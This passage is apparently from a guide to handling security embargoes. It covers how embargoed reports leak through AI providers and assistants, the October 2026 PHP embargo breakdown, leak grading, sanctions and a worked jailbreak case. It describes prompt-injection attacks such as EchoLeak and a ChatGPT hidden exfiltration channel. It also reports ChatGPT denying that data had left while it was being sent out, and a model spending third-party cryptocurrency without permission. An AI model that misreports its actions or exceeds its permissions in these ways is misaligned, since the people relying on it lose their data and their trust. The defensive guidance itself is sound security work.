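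Some of the stolen requests in the other two breaches had the zero-retention setting turned on. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. In the largest breach, some stolen keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports Dragos's interpretation that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, deleting the text after processing could not have protected it.

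Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models cheaply, some sellers turned on logging and read their customers' prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. These included about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention.

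In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three computers and three phones. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so KBY Technologies concludes that the person had a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links would explain it equally well. In either case, the provider had kept data from the prompt for longer than a 14-day embargo.

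Many of these requests went through more than one company. OpenRouter, for example, passes customers' requests to outside companies that run the models, and each company involved can see the whole text. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each a provider's entry point for one model), some as a precaution. OpenRouter itself had not been breached. By default, it still allows providers that may store data, and opting out of training doesn't exclude them.

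### When an assistant finds the report for a colleague

A company-wide AI assistant can search the files an employee is allowed to open. Companies often give employees access to far more files than they would ever look for, so an embargoed report in a shared folder may stay secret only because nobody knows it is there. An employee with access who asks the assistant about current safety problems might get a summary of the report. There is no known public case of an embargoed report leaking to a colleague this way.

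The closest documented case is a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails that companies had labelled confidential, even when they had set a policy to block this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the fault to a coding error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to TechInformed, customers first reported the fault on January 21, and the fix had reached most affected organizations by February 20. Microsoft did not disclose how many organizations were affected.

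Microsoft maintained that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). If so, the fault did not show one employee's mail to another, but it did put confidential text into a system their company had configured to ignore it. A security team's drafts and sent mail would contain its unfinished advisories and replies to a coordinator.

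Even when it works, a label that keeps a file from Copilot in some Office programs leaves it available in Teams and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*. A TLP:RED label has even less effect, because software that doesn't recognize it treats it as ordinary text.

### Hidden instructions in a document

A model can't reliably distinguish the text it should work on from the instructions it should follow. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email or document for somebody's assistant to read. This technique is called prompt injection.

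EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker steal data by sending a single email, without the victim clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences, including a classifier Microsoft had built to catch malicious instructions. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no attacker had used the flaw to get customers' data (Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*).

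The security company Check Point found a comparable flaw in ChatGPT. The part of ChatGPT that runs code was supposed to have no direct connection to the internet, but data could leave through a hidden channel. A single malicious prompt could make a conversation silently send the user's messages and uploaded files to a stranger. In Check Point's demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results and asked whether the data had gone anywhere. ChatGPT replied that it had not, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's name and diagnosis. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports no attacks on real users. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished the fix on February 20, 2026.

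The programmer Simon Willison argues that a system is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out (Willison, 2025). Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A security team can't easily remove the second because its job includes opening reports from strangers. It therefore has to limit which private data the tool can read or where the tool can send data.

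### Agents that publish, and flaws that expose accounts

A coding agent asked to fix a flaw could also reveal it by submitting the change to a public repository with a clear explanation of what was wrong. Similarly, a human engineer's explanation of a public patch helped reveal Meltdown. There is no publicly known case of an agent posting an embargoed weakness.

Agents have exceeded their permissions in other ways. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed seven incidents involving its models, including one in which a model spent a third party's test cryptocurrency without permission (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission*, 2026). The disclosure also covered access to non-public data. Dahlman thought agents were probably a greater risk to embargoes than training, and quoted a statement from the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, that its agent could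 read files without asking, except those the user had listed in advance.

Ordinary bugs can show one customer's text to another. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Even a title can reveal too much about an embargoed weakness.

An attacker who takes over an employee's AI account may also gain access to whatever the employee has connected to it. On July 25, 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining two serious flaws, one in a software library that opens image files. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob explain that the accounts gave them access to OpenAI's internal code, because the employees had connected ChatGPT to it. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they had one employee's coding agent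 propose a change to the code. A criminal could have searched everything connected to those accounts, which at an AI developer might include jailbreak reports.

### Has an AI tool ever broken an embargo?

No embargo is publicly known to have broken because of an AI tool. The explained breaches had human causes. A forum user who revealed the PHP flaws early claimed not to have known about any restriction (Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). In November 2026, a security company published details of another flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch, according to Space Rogue's *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026).

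This record is only mildly reassuring. An attacker who steals a report from an AI company won't announce where it came from, and others will probably assume the attacker found the weakness independently. The three companies in the Dragos study didn't notice the thefts themselves. AI has also contributed to broken embargoes indirectly. Stanley wrote that the flood of AI-assisted reports was causing more accidents that ended OpenStack's embargoes early.

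### The dispute over cloud and local models

On oss-security, Bachmeyer took the strictest position: "Use of cloud LLM services should be assumed to break an embargo". Bachmeyer argued that if maintainers commonly used these services for embargoed work, the services would become immensely valuable targets for attackers. The Dragos study, published almost seven months later, supports this prediction. The thieves in the study were testing cloud keys. There is no evidence that they looked for vulnerability reports, but they could search the data they had copied at any time.

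Bachmeyer's rule is a sensible default for personal accounts and for services that pass requests to unnamed companies, but it is too broad to apply to every cloud service. PHP takes its security reports through a form on GitHub, another company's cloud service, and few people would say this breaks the embargo on every report. A direct contract with one provider that keeps no data is closer to PHP's arrangement than to a marketplace of anonymous sellers. Dragos considers going directly to the company that runs the model the smallest exposure available in the cloud, although it also saw large US providers come back and open links after a request.

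Bachmeyer would allow models that run on the user's own computer. Taiwan's Executive Yuan has a similar rule for its staff. They may not give confidential information to generative AI, except to closed models on its own premises, depending on the classification level, once the setup is confirmed to be secure. With a local model, the provider doesn't receive the secret, so its retention terms don't apply. But hidden instructions could still make the model leak the secret if it can reach the internet. A supposedly local tool may also send the work elsewhere, as Ollama, a popular program for running open models at home, does in its cloud mode.

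Dahlman was less concerned about training because of the time it takes. The 14-day limit on linux-distros is far shorter than the time needed to train a large model, and even 90 days is probably too short for training to be the main worry. A colleague of Stanley's estimated the delay at about six months. Stanley doubted that the delay was the same for every service or would stay that long.

The argument holds for an ordinary bug, because the patch is public by the time a new model has learned about the bug. It is weaker for a jailbreak of an open-weight model, because people may have to keep the prompt secret for years after the embargo ends. It also doesn't apply to theft, since some attackers in the Dragos study tried stolen keys within hours.

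ROI AI, the vendor that had objected to OpenStack making its report public, wanted security discussions to stay in a restricted area where teams use LLMs to analyse them for related flaws. That is reasonable, provided the restriction also covers the LLM. Stanley first thought nobody should use an LLM to write patches or advisories under embargo, but many OpenStack maintainers relied on LLMs so heavily that they resisted being told to stop. Stanley instead asked colleagues to be careful with public LLM services.

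A ban also harms security if it slows the repair. If the daily chance of rediscovery is 1%, as CERT/CC guessed for the worked case, shortening an embargo from 28 days to 14 cuts the total chance from about 24% to 13%. If a leak and a rediscovery are equally bad, a tool that saved those two weeks would be worth using unless its chance of leaking the secret was above about 13%. For a tool that saved only one day, that chance would have to be below 1%. This favours using AI to write and test a difficult fix, but not to tidy up meeting notes.

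### How PHP's security team uses AI

PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, it published 15 vulnerabilities and closed another 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team can no longer realistically handle this volume by hand.

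The team uses Daybreak Red, the highest tier of an OpenAI programme for security work, which is open only to approved defenders. The model follows a reporter's proof of concept through PHP's code and checks whether the claimed harm is real. It also groups reports with the same root cause and suggests which to read first. Earlier in the year, the team also had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

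People make every decision. A team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict, and a person sets the severity and writes or reviews every patch. These checks catch a model's mistakes, but they don't protect confidentiality, because the provider has already received the report. Daubois doesn't discuss what OpenAI may keep. Any project that accepts such access should get the terms in writing, especially because the companies offering it also look for flaws in the same software.

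### When the report is about the model that reads it

Unlike most software vulnerability reports, a jailbreak report may contain text written to override the instructions of the same AI model that reads it. A triage tool built on that model might follow the prompt and produce the weapons-related answer, which then goes into the tool's logs, where more people can see it. Once the developer's new filter is working, the same tool may refuse to process the report.

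Using another company's model creates different problems. If B's engineers give the report to an assistant that runs on A's model, A may receive B's test results, which the embargo was meant to keep from it. If the assistant belongs to a fifth company, that company may learn about a weakness in four of its competitors' models and perhaps in its own. A provider may also flag text about weapons for human review, so a no-retention contract should specify whether the provider may keep flagged text.

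A developer can avoid the second set of problems by running its own model on its own servers. It should still remove the prompt before asking for a summary or translation. For work that requires the prompt, such as testing a filter, the developer should treat the model as hostile and give it no access to email, other files or the internet.

### Working rules and their costs

None of these precautions is enough alone. A coordinator could ask recipients to follow all six when handling the prompt and the full report, but could relax them for a general description.

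| Rule | What it helps prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use only AI tools approved for this embargo, and count each provider as a recipient | Staff pasting the report into whatever tool is open | Slower work, and complaints from people who rely on other tools |
| Sign a no-retention contract directly with the company that runs the model | Storage, training and extra companies in the chain | Legal work that a volunteer project may be unable to do |
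| Keep the files where no company-wide assistant can search them | Colleagues without clearance getting a summary | Harder searching and handovers |
| Run agents on an isolated computer with only the files they need | Theft through hidden instructions, and accidental publication | Agents can't look things up or install software |
| Record who opened each file and with which tool | Leaks that nobody can trace | Somebody has to read the logs |
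| Put a different marker in each recipient's copy | Thefts that nobody notices | False alarms, and extra work for the coordinator |

The contract gives the organization a claim against a provider that breaks its promise, but it doesn't stop an intruder. An organization can instead buy its own machine to run AI models on, though Dragos thinks this makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. An AI developer can easily justify that expense for jailbreak reports, but a volunteer project with two embargoes a year may do better to handle them without AI.

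Access logs should record the names of the file and the tool, but not the text. A log that includes the text is another copy of the secret, and usually more people can read it than the original.

As in the Dragos case, the coordinator marks each person's copy of the report with a unique web address that nobody has reason to visit. A visit shows that a person or program has read that copy, although it may only be a security scanner that opens every link. A careful thief won't visit the address, and an AI-written summary may leave it out, so a lack of visits doesn't prove that the report is still secret. The marker belongs in the text around the jailbreak prompt, because changing the prompt itself could change how well it works.

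### AI tools in the worked case

Before it sends anyone the prompt in the invented worked case, CERT/CC also asks which AI tools can read the recipients' email and files. It puts a different unused web address in each copy of the report.

A has a meeting assistant that sends its notes to everyone on the invitation, including two managers who don't have clearance for the prompt. A turns it off for calls about the embargo. B's three engineers use a coding assistant that runs on A's model, so B moves them to its own model on an isolated server. The move takes a day and a half out of their time to build the filter.

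D's engineers want a translation of the report. The report's prompt also works on their own model, so they remove it and have the model translate the rest on a computer with no network connection.

On day 9, CERT/CC sees a visit from C's own network to the web address in one C engineer's copy of the report. The engineer had saved the decrypted report in a team folder, where a security scanner opened the link. Nobody outside C had seen the report, but the company-wide assistant also searched that folder and could have summarized the report for about 60 people. C's logs show that nobody had opened the file or asked the assistant a question that retrieved it. C deletes the file, clears it from the assistant's index and tells the coordinator, which sends the engineer a new copy with a new address.

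CERT/CC asks the researcher the same question about tools. Before sending the first report, the researcher had used a personal account on a fifth company's chatbot to improve the wording of the description. The text named the four developers but didn't include the prompt. The researcher deletes the conversation and asks the company to confirm that it has kept no copy. CERT/CC adds the company to its record of who may know about the weakness, because deleting the conversation doesn't undo any earlier use of the text.

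## When the embargo leaks: what to do in the first hours

The scare at C on day 9 of the worked case never left the company. When a secret does get out, the people keeping it may have only a few hours to decide whether to wait, publish earlier than planned or publish immediately, and much of what they hear in those hours will be wrong. The best recent example is from October 2026, when an embargo on two PHP flaws broke down. Several participants have since explained what they did, and security companies recorded what attackers tried.

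### The PHP embargo

The flaws in PHP could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in, and by some estimates PHP runs more than 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) is the main account of the embargo. A developer working for the Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers, noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, when nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. PHP's security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, and the team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one.

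Calif worked that out in August 2026, twelve days into an audit of PHP. It reported the attack on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz reported further ways to attack on August 24, and OpenAI added more on September 18.

The repair then had to reach users, which takes longer for PHP than for a web browser because the project publishes source code, while most people install PHP from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or a ready-made server image. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who handled communication for the PHP team, explained that the team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, so that their rules could protect sites whose owners were slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team had no direct contact with. Close to 100 vendors were eventually working under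 the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the main flaw |
| August 24 | Wiz reports further attacks |
| October 12 | PHP reserves two CVE identifiers |
| October 16 | Chainguard gets a hint and finds the flaw that night |
| October 17 | Chainguard receives the full details |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The identifiers circulate online |
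| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| October 21, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

In the first public leak, the identifiers appeared on forums and social media with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of the actual 9.2. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that no technical details were public at that point. The Foundation brought its announcement forward and moved the release from October 22 to October 21. It didn't release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

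One of the people who had posted the identifiers, a Hacker News user called petecooper, apologized afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, petecooper had wanted to warn people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle that this update was urgent, and had heard from a contact that there was no embargo. If this account is true, the information reached someone who hadn't been told about the embargo and couldn't be expected to keep it. Other people were leaking too, so this post probably didn't decide the outcome.

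Then Calif, which had found the attack, published a video of it working against real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the Foundation thinks the video sped up other people's attempts to build an attack. Less than twelve hours later, Chainguard released its fixed builds, and anyone could study the repair while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

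### Chainguard's defence and the Foundation's reply

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologized to the maintainers for the extra stress but defended the decision. According to the account Barnes summarizes, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on October 16 that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. It got the full details the next day, saw that some of its findings matched, and helped test the fixes.

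Lorenc says that by the night of October 20, several other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing attacks on real systems. After a video call with other researchers, Lorenc decided to release the builds to everyone, not just customers, because Chainguard had easily found the flaw and built an attack, much was already public, and there was evidence of attacks. Lorenc adds that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is such evidence.

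Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, calls that evidence false: "There were no confirmed exploits." Vendors had reported probing, meaning that people were sending requests that might or might not work. Adermann also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, but Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Neither has said exactly who heard what, or when.

The later evidence mostly supports Adermann on whether attacks had succeeded. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which uses the nickname for the two flaws, describes a request shaped like an attack that reached one of its decoy servers at 21:57 on October 20, about two hours after the video. But the decoys can't run an attack, so they record attempts without showing whether any would have worked. Amazon later found attempts dating back to October 17, which Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started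 Days Before Patches* (2026) describes as the start of exploitation. If Amazon is right, somebody outside the embargo was probably trying the flaw three days before the identifiers leaked, although an attempt that early could also have come from a participant's testing.

Companies also used the word "exploitation" for different things. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) quotes Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel, who thought some meant careful attacks by skilled groups, while others were counting mass attempts with code that didn't work. Sophos, another security company, reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. Two days after the release, dozens of experts told Greig that no attempt had yet succeeded.

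Successful attacks came later. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which tracks attacks on deliberately vulnerable servers, records the first at 05:14 on October 28, a week after the fix. GreyNoise had counted at least six by the next day. Another company, Dream, reported that a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

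Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that if probing can end an embargo then no embargo can last, because someone is always probing. This is a little unfair to Lorenc, because although background scanning is constant, requests shaped to fit an unpublished flaw are a sign that it has leaked. Such requests are a good reason to call the coordinator and reconsider the date, but not for one company in a hundred to choose a new date alone.

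The early builds may have done little direct harm, and nobody has shown that an attacker used them. GreyNoise saw its earliest related activity 55 minutes after Chainguard published them, but the tool responsible had one of the leaked identifiers in its name, so its author may not have needed anything from Chainguard. The worse effect is on the next embargo, because a distributor that expects a competitor to ship six hours early has a reason to ship even earlier.

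### Did outsiders rebuild the attack with AI?

Screenshots on social media seemed to show that people outside the embargo had built working attacks. Dusch checked several of these attacks and found that they worked only against a specially modified server image. The PHP team watched the demonstrations that circulated on the evening of October 20 and identified none that worked. VulnCheck later counted hundreds of supposed proofs of concept on GitHub, very few of them legitimate.

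The claim that an outsider rebuilt a working attack with AI before the release remains unconfirmed. The best-described case is Chainguard's own, and it comes from the person who most needed to show that the flaw was easy to find. The finding is still plausible, because two other companies had found the same root cause on the same day in August.

### Why a hint is now enough

A person looking for a serious flaw normally has to decide where to look and when to give up. A hint settles both decisions. Suppose having a model search one program thoroughly costs $1,000, one program in 500 has a flaw this serious, and the model finds it in one search out of five. Without a hint, finding a flaw would cost about $2.5 million on average. Someone who knows which program has the flaw would spend about $5,000 on average, and would also know that four failed searches are no reason to stop.

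A hint helps people find a flaw more than it helps them exploit it. VulnCheck developed a way around one of the standard protections on PHP servers and called the work "far from trivial". That difficulty, and perhaps some luck, gave PHP users a week to respond. Jailbreaks offer less of this protection, because once a hint leads someone to a working prompt, there is usually nothing left to build.

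A public fix is an even better hint about a flaw than a rumour. Probes for the flaw in cohttp, a library that handles web requests for programs written in OCaml, began about ten minutes after the fix became visible. To be that quick, whoever sent them probably needed software that watches public code and a model that reads the changes. A follow-up to the Linux flaw Copy Fail also came out after an outsider saw a public patch and understood what it was for.

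In 2017, people took much longer to read patches, or were less interested in them. That July, the researcher Mathy Vanhoef told OpenBSD about KRACK, a set of attacks on Wi-Fi encryption, with publication planned for around the end of August. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, complained that making volunteers hold back a finished patch for a month was discouraging, and Vanhoef agreed to let the project fix the problem quietly. CERT/CC then joined the coordination, and the date moved to October 16. OpenBSD still released its patch at the end of August, nearly seven weeks before everyone else.

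Vanhoef later called the agreement a bad decision, because others could have found the attacks by inspecting the patch. He said OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo. An OpenBSD developer replied that the project had kept to the original deal and that Vanhoef had accepted this. Both accounts can be true, because the date had changed and no one had properly renegotiated the early permission. No attack is known to have come from the quiet patch, but expecting seven weeks of silence after a public fix would be very optimistic now.

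When an embargo date changes, the coordinator should ask every recipient to confirm the new date in writing, and should treat any earlier permission to release a fix as expired.

### Grading the leak

The people running an embargo need to know what is out before they can decide what to do about it. Four grades are enough.

| Grade | What outsiders know | PHP example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
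| Existence | A serious weakness will soon become public | The hint to Chainguard | Hold, and ask who talked |
| Location | Which product or part of it has the weakness | The identifiers, once people linked them to PHP | Bring the date forward if recipients can be ready |
| Details | How the weakness works, wholly or in part | Calif's video; Chainguard's builds | Bring the date forward to hours or a few days |
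| Working exploit | A method that outsiders can use as it stands | None confirmed before the release | Release at once whatever protects people |

A coordinator should grade the leak by what a capable outsider could work out from it by the next morning. The hint to Chainguard disclosed that a flaw existed and also named PHP, and one night later the company had the details. For popular software, leaking the location of a flaw now reveals almost as much as leaking its details. Naming a model that is vulnerable to a jailbreak reveals much less, because people already assume that every model has jailbreaks, but a phrase that describes the technique reveals far more.

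A reported leak may be false, so somebody in the group should be able to test a supposed exploit on an isolated computer within an hour. Otherwise the participants may end an embargo because of a fake screenshot, or ignore a real attack after seeing a dozen fakes.

### Hold, bring forward or release

Waiting for the planned release gives any attackers who already have a working attack more time to use it, but releasing early endangers users who can't yet get the fix. Let W be the number of hours until the planned release, q the chance that attackers already have a working attack, and s the share of users whose supplier has no fix ready.

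If the participants wait, everyone is exposed for W hours with probability q, so the average exposure is qW. If they release now, attackers learn of the flaw, and the share s has no fix for those W hours, which gives sW. Releasing immediately is therefore better only if:

q > s

Users take a long time to install the fix, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because the delay comes after the release either way. One day after the PHP release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted about 1 million PHP services on a fixed version and more than 41 million on affected ones.

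Suppose that half of PHP's users had no package ready on the evening of October 20. Releasing immediately would then have made sense only if attackers were more likely than not to have a working attack, and the PHP team had looked for one and found none. Bringing the date forward by a day seems right. It gave distributors most of a night and a morning to finish packaging, which reduced the share of users without a package, while the video was raising the chance that attackers had a working attack. The best time to release is roughly when that chance exceeds that share, and the participants can reach that point sooner by helping the slowest recipients.

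The rule slightly favours waiting because it assumes that attackers can use a published fix immediately. In the PHP case, GreyNoise first saw a successful attack a week later. Six extra hours of study therefore probably gave attackers little, which helps Chainguard's case more than its critics allow. But nobody could have counted on a week's delay at 07:41 on October 21.

A leak can also help defenders who weren't told. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes how the company used the leaked details to write a rule that blocks the attack. The rule went live almost four hours before PHP released its fix and blocked its first request after 24 minutes. Attackers clearly became much more interested once the flaws were official. The rule had blocked 18 internet addresses before the fix came out, and by October 25 the company had seen 1,187, half of which sent only one request.

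For an AI jailbreak, "release" means announcing the weakness and any precautions without publishing the prompt. The share s is zero for a hosted model whose filter is running, and for open weights it is the share of users whose host hasn't installed the filter.

### The first hours, in order

1. Whoever notices the leak saves a copy with the time and the address, and sends it to the coordinator over the embargo's own channel. They don't repost it, reply to it or paste it into a search engine.
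2. The coordinator tells every recipient within an hour. A recipient that caused the leak says so, even if it isn't sure.
3. Someone tests any claimed exploit, and the coordinator grades the leak.
4. Each recipient reports how soon its users could have a fix and whether it has seen attempts. Developers of hosted models search their recent requests.
5. The person in charge decides to hold, bring the date forward or release, and sets a time to look at the decision again, no more than six hours away.
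6. If the public is already discussing the weakness, the coordinator posts a short statement with the correct release time, any precaution that is safe to mention, and no technical details.

The statement confirms that there is something to find, so silence is better when only a few people have seen a rumour. Once the identifiers were spreading with the wrong time and score, PHP had little to lose by correcting them, and site owners could use the information. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out. Going offline is disruptive, but it works even when no patch exists.

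### Who decides, and what counts as exploitation

PHP's failure to choose a fix in 2024 shows why a group shouldn't need consensus in an emergency. Its security team has since started to allow majority decisions. Even a vote is too slow when a leak happens overnight, so an embargo needs one named person, with a deputy in another time zone, who can move the disclosure date earlier without asking anyone. For software, that person should be one of the maintainers, who also make the final decision on early notice in OpenAI's five-stage plan. For a jailbreak that affects several rival developers, it should be the coordinator. Postponing disclosure should require everyone's agreement, because a delay leaves everyone exposed.

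CERT/CC's principles let anyone leave an embargo, so Chainguard was free to leave, but they don't provide a responsible way to do it. A rule for early release could require a recipient that thinks it must release early to tell the person in charge why, and require that person to answer within an hour. If no answer came, or the recipient still disagreed, it would have to give all the other recipients two hours' notice before releasing anything. Two hours is too short for most distributors to finish their packages, but they can warn customers and call in staff. A recipient that saw a confirmed attack on its own customers could protect them immediately and explain afterwards.

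Lorenc and Adermann would have had less to argue about if the group had agreed beforehand on what it would treat as exploitation.

| What somebody sees | Is it exploitation? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for systems that have the weakness | No | Record it |
| Requests shaped like the attack, with no sign of success | No, but the secret may be out | Review the date within an hour |
| A captured attack that works when someone else repeats it on a standard installation | Yes | Release |
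| A real system, or a vulnerable decoy, running an attacker's commands | Yes | Release |

GreyNoise applies the last test to its own servers and counts a success only when the web server has run operating-system commands. A second organization should confirm any success before the embargo ends, and Sophos's retraction is a good reason to require this. The check should take at most an hour or two, because a real attacker won't wait for it.

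The equivalent test for a jailbreak is whether someone outside the embargo has used the method to get a harmful answer. An attempt that the model refuses counts as a probe, and developers can search their request logs for both probes and successful uses. Downloaded copies leave no such logs, so the closest substitute is a publicly available prompt that works when the coordinator tests it on an offline copy.

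### Sanctions

The usual threat for leaking is exclusion from the next embargo. This has become a weaker threat because a company that can find a flaw overnight from a hint will sometimes know the secret anyway. Exclusion also harms people who did nothing wrong. If PHP's maintainers stopped giving Chainguard patches early, Chainguard's customers would be exposed for longer after every release. If the maintainers excluded Calif over the video, they might lose the next serious report.

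A better set of sanctions depends on what the recipient did and why.

| Breach | Example | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| An accident, corrected quickly | Calif's video | A written explanation to the group, and a second person to approve publications |
| Releasing a fix early in good faith, without asking | Chainguard's builds | Notice only in the last day or two of the next few embargoes |
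| Publishing details early for attention | A security company's blog post in November 2026 | No credit in the advisory, and no early notice for a year |
| Passing attack code to outsiders | Hangzhou DPtech's leak of Microsoft's code in 2012 | Expulsion |

Vanhoef's decision about OpenBSD is a precedent for giving late notice to a recipient that has already released early once. Late notice keeps the recipient's users reasonably safe and makes a second early release less tempting, because the recipient has less time to do it.

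The November blog post that Space Rogue complained about came out about as early as Chainguard's builds, but it was worse in one respect because it helped readers attack a flaw that nobody could yet patch. Space Rogue thought the motive was marketing. Removing the company's name from the advisory is a fitting response to that, although it won't deter a company if being first brings it enough publicity.

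None of this should apply to someone like petecooper, who never agreed to the embargo. The group should look for the person who passed the information on without mentioning the restriction. It should announce sanctions only after the release, because a company that fears punishment may hide what it knows during the hours when the others most need to hear it.

Excluding an AI developer isn't a realistic sanction when its own model has the weakness. The coordinator can instead let fewer of the developer's staff see the prompt, publish the developer's part in the leak, or ask it to test its filters with an outside evaluator. These penalties are mild, and a large developer might accept them in order to announce early.

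### A filter gives the method away in the worked case

In the invented example, A, B and C have had filters running since day 14, and the companies that host D's model expect theirs on day 21. On the morning of day 18, C updates its filter. An engineer has left an internal label in the new refusal message that describes the technique in four words. C's users start seeing the label when the filter mistakenly blocks harmless questions.

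By 11:00 someone has posted a screenshot on a forum, and other users are comparing which questions get the message. One of B's engineers sees the thread and tells CERT/CC. Nobody has posted a working prompt, but a reply near the top has guessed roughly how the method works. CERT/CC grades the leak as "details".

C offers to withdraw the update. CERT/CC asks it to remove the label but leave the filter on, because without the filter the method would work on C's model again just as people were learning about it. C changes the message within 40 minutes. B finds 31 requests since the morning that resemble the method, and A finds 12. The filters blocked all of these requests, which count as probing under the group's definition.

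The researcher wants to publish that afternoon. None of D's hosts has a filter yet, so s is 100% for their customers, and no value of q could justify publishing then. CERT/CC immediately sends the filter to the five hosts, three days early. Three expect to install it within a day and the other two by the evening of day 20. CERT/CC guesses there is a 20% chance that an outsider will have a working prompt by the next day, and a 40% chance by day 21, when all five hosts should be ready. It moves the end of the embargo from day 28 to day 21 and tells the government institutes the new date.

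D objects because it had hoped to use the last week to warn more companies that build on its model. CERT/CC keeps the date but lets D prepare a message to send to all 40 of its contacts the moment the embargo ends. If a working prompt appears in public before then, CERT/CC will publish a warning without the prompt within two hours, even if the hosts haven't finished.

C stays on the list. Because it didn't notice the leak, it agrees to have someone outside the filter team check, before the next update, every message its users can see. CERT/CC adds C's part in the leak to the record it will publish later.

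At midnight, someone on the forum shares a prompt that they say works. CERT/CC tries it 20 times on an offline copy of D's model. The model refuses every time, so CERT/CC doesn't change the date the embargo ends.

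## Ending the embargo: checking the fixes and publishing

The embargo in the worked case ends on day 21. Because that date can arrive before anyone is protected, the coordinator should check before publishing that each party is running its defence, that someone outside that party has tested it, and that the public notice lists who is still exposed.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show why the outside test matters. PHP's team spent ten weeks on the fix, but four weeks after releasing it, they had to patch seven more critical problems. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) lists an incomplete fix for the original flaws among them. The PHP Foundation explains that the flaws were hard to fix without breaking other people's software because they were in code that nearly every request uses.

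Outside testing can take months. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau described a flaw that let outsiders partly guess numbers that help protect internet connections. For about three months, the kernel team proposed fixes, and the researchers who had reported the flaw tested them and replied, "it still isn't sufficient". Tarreau (2023) thought nobody should have to publish before such work is finished unless it has stalled, and he suggested counting seven days without discussion as a stall.

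### Testing a filter that only lowers a success rate

A tester can check many software patches by running the proof of concept again. If it worked every time before and now fails, the patch has stopped that attack. A filter against a jailbreak, however, may only reduce how often the attack works. If the success rate falls from 80% to 3%, a tester who tries the prompt five times will probably see it fail every time and conclude that the problem is gone.

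Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, gives a reasonable model for such tests. For each of the weaknesses measured, Schwarz made 50 or 100 attempts per model, each in a fresh session, and two reviewers scored at least a fifth of the results. The paper reports a 95% Wilson interval for each rate, which is a range of true rates that fit the observed count. If *n* attempts produce no successes, the top of that range is:

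3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Attempts, all blocked | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 77% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 53% |
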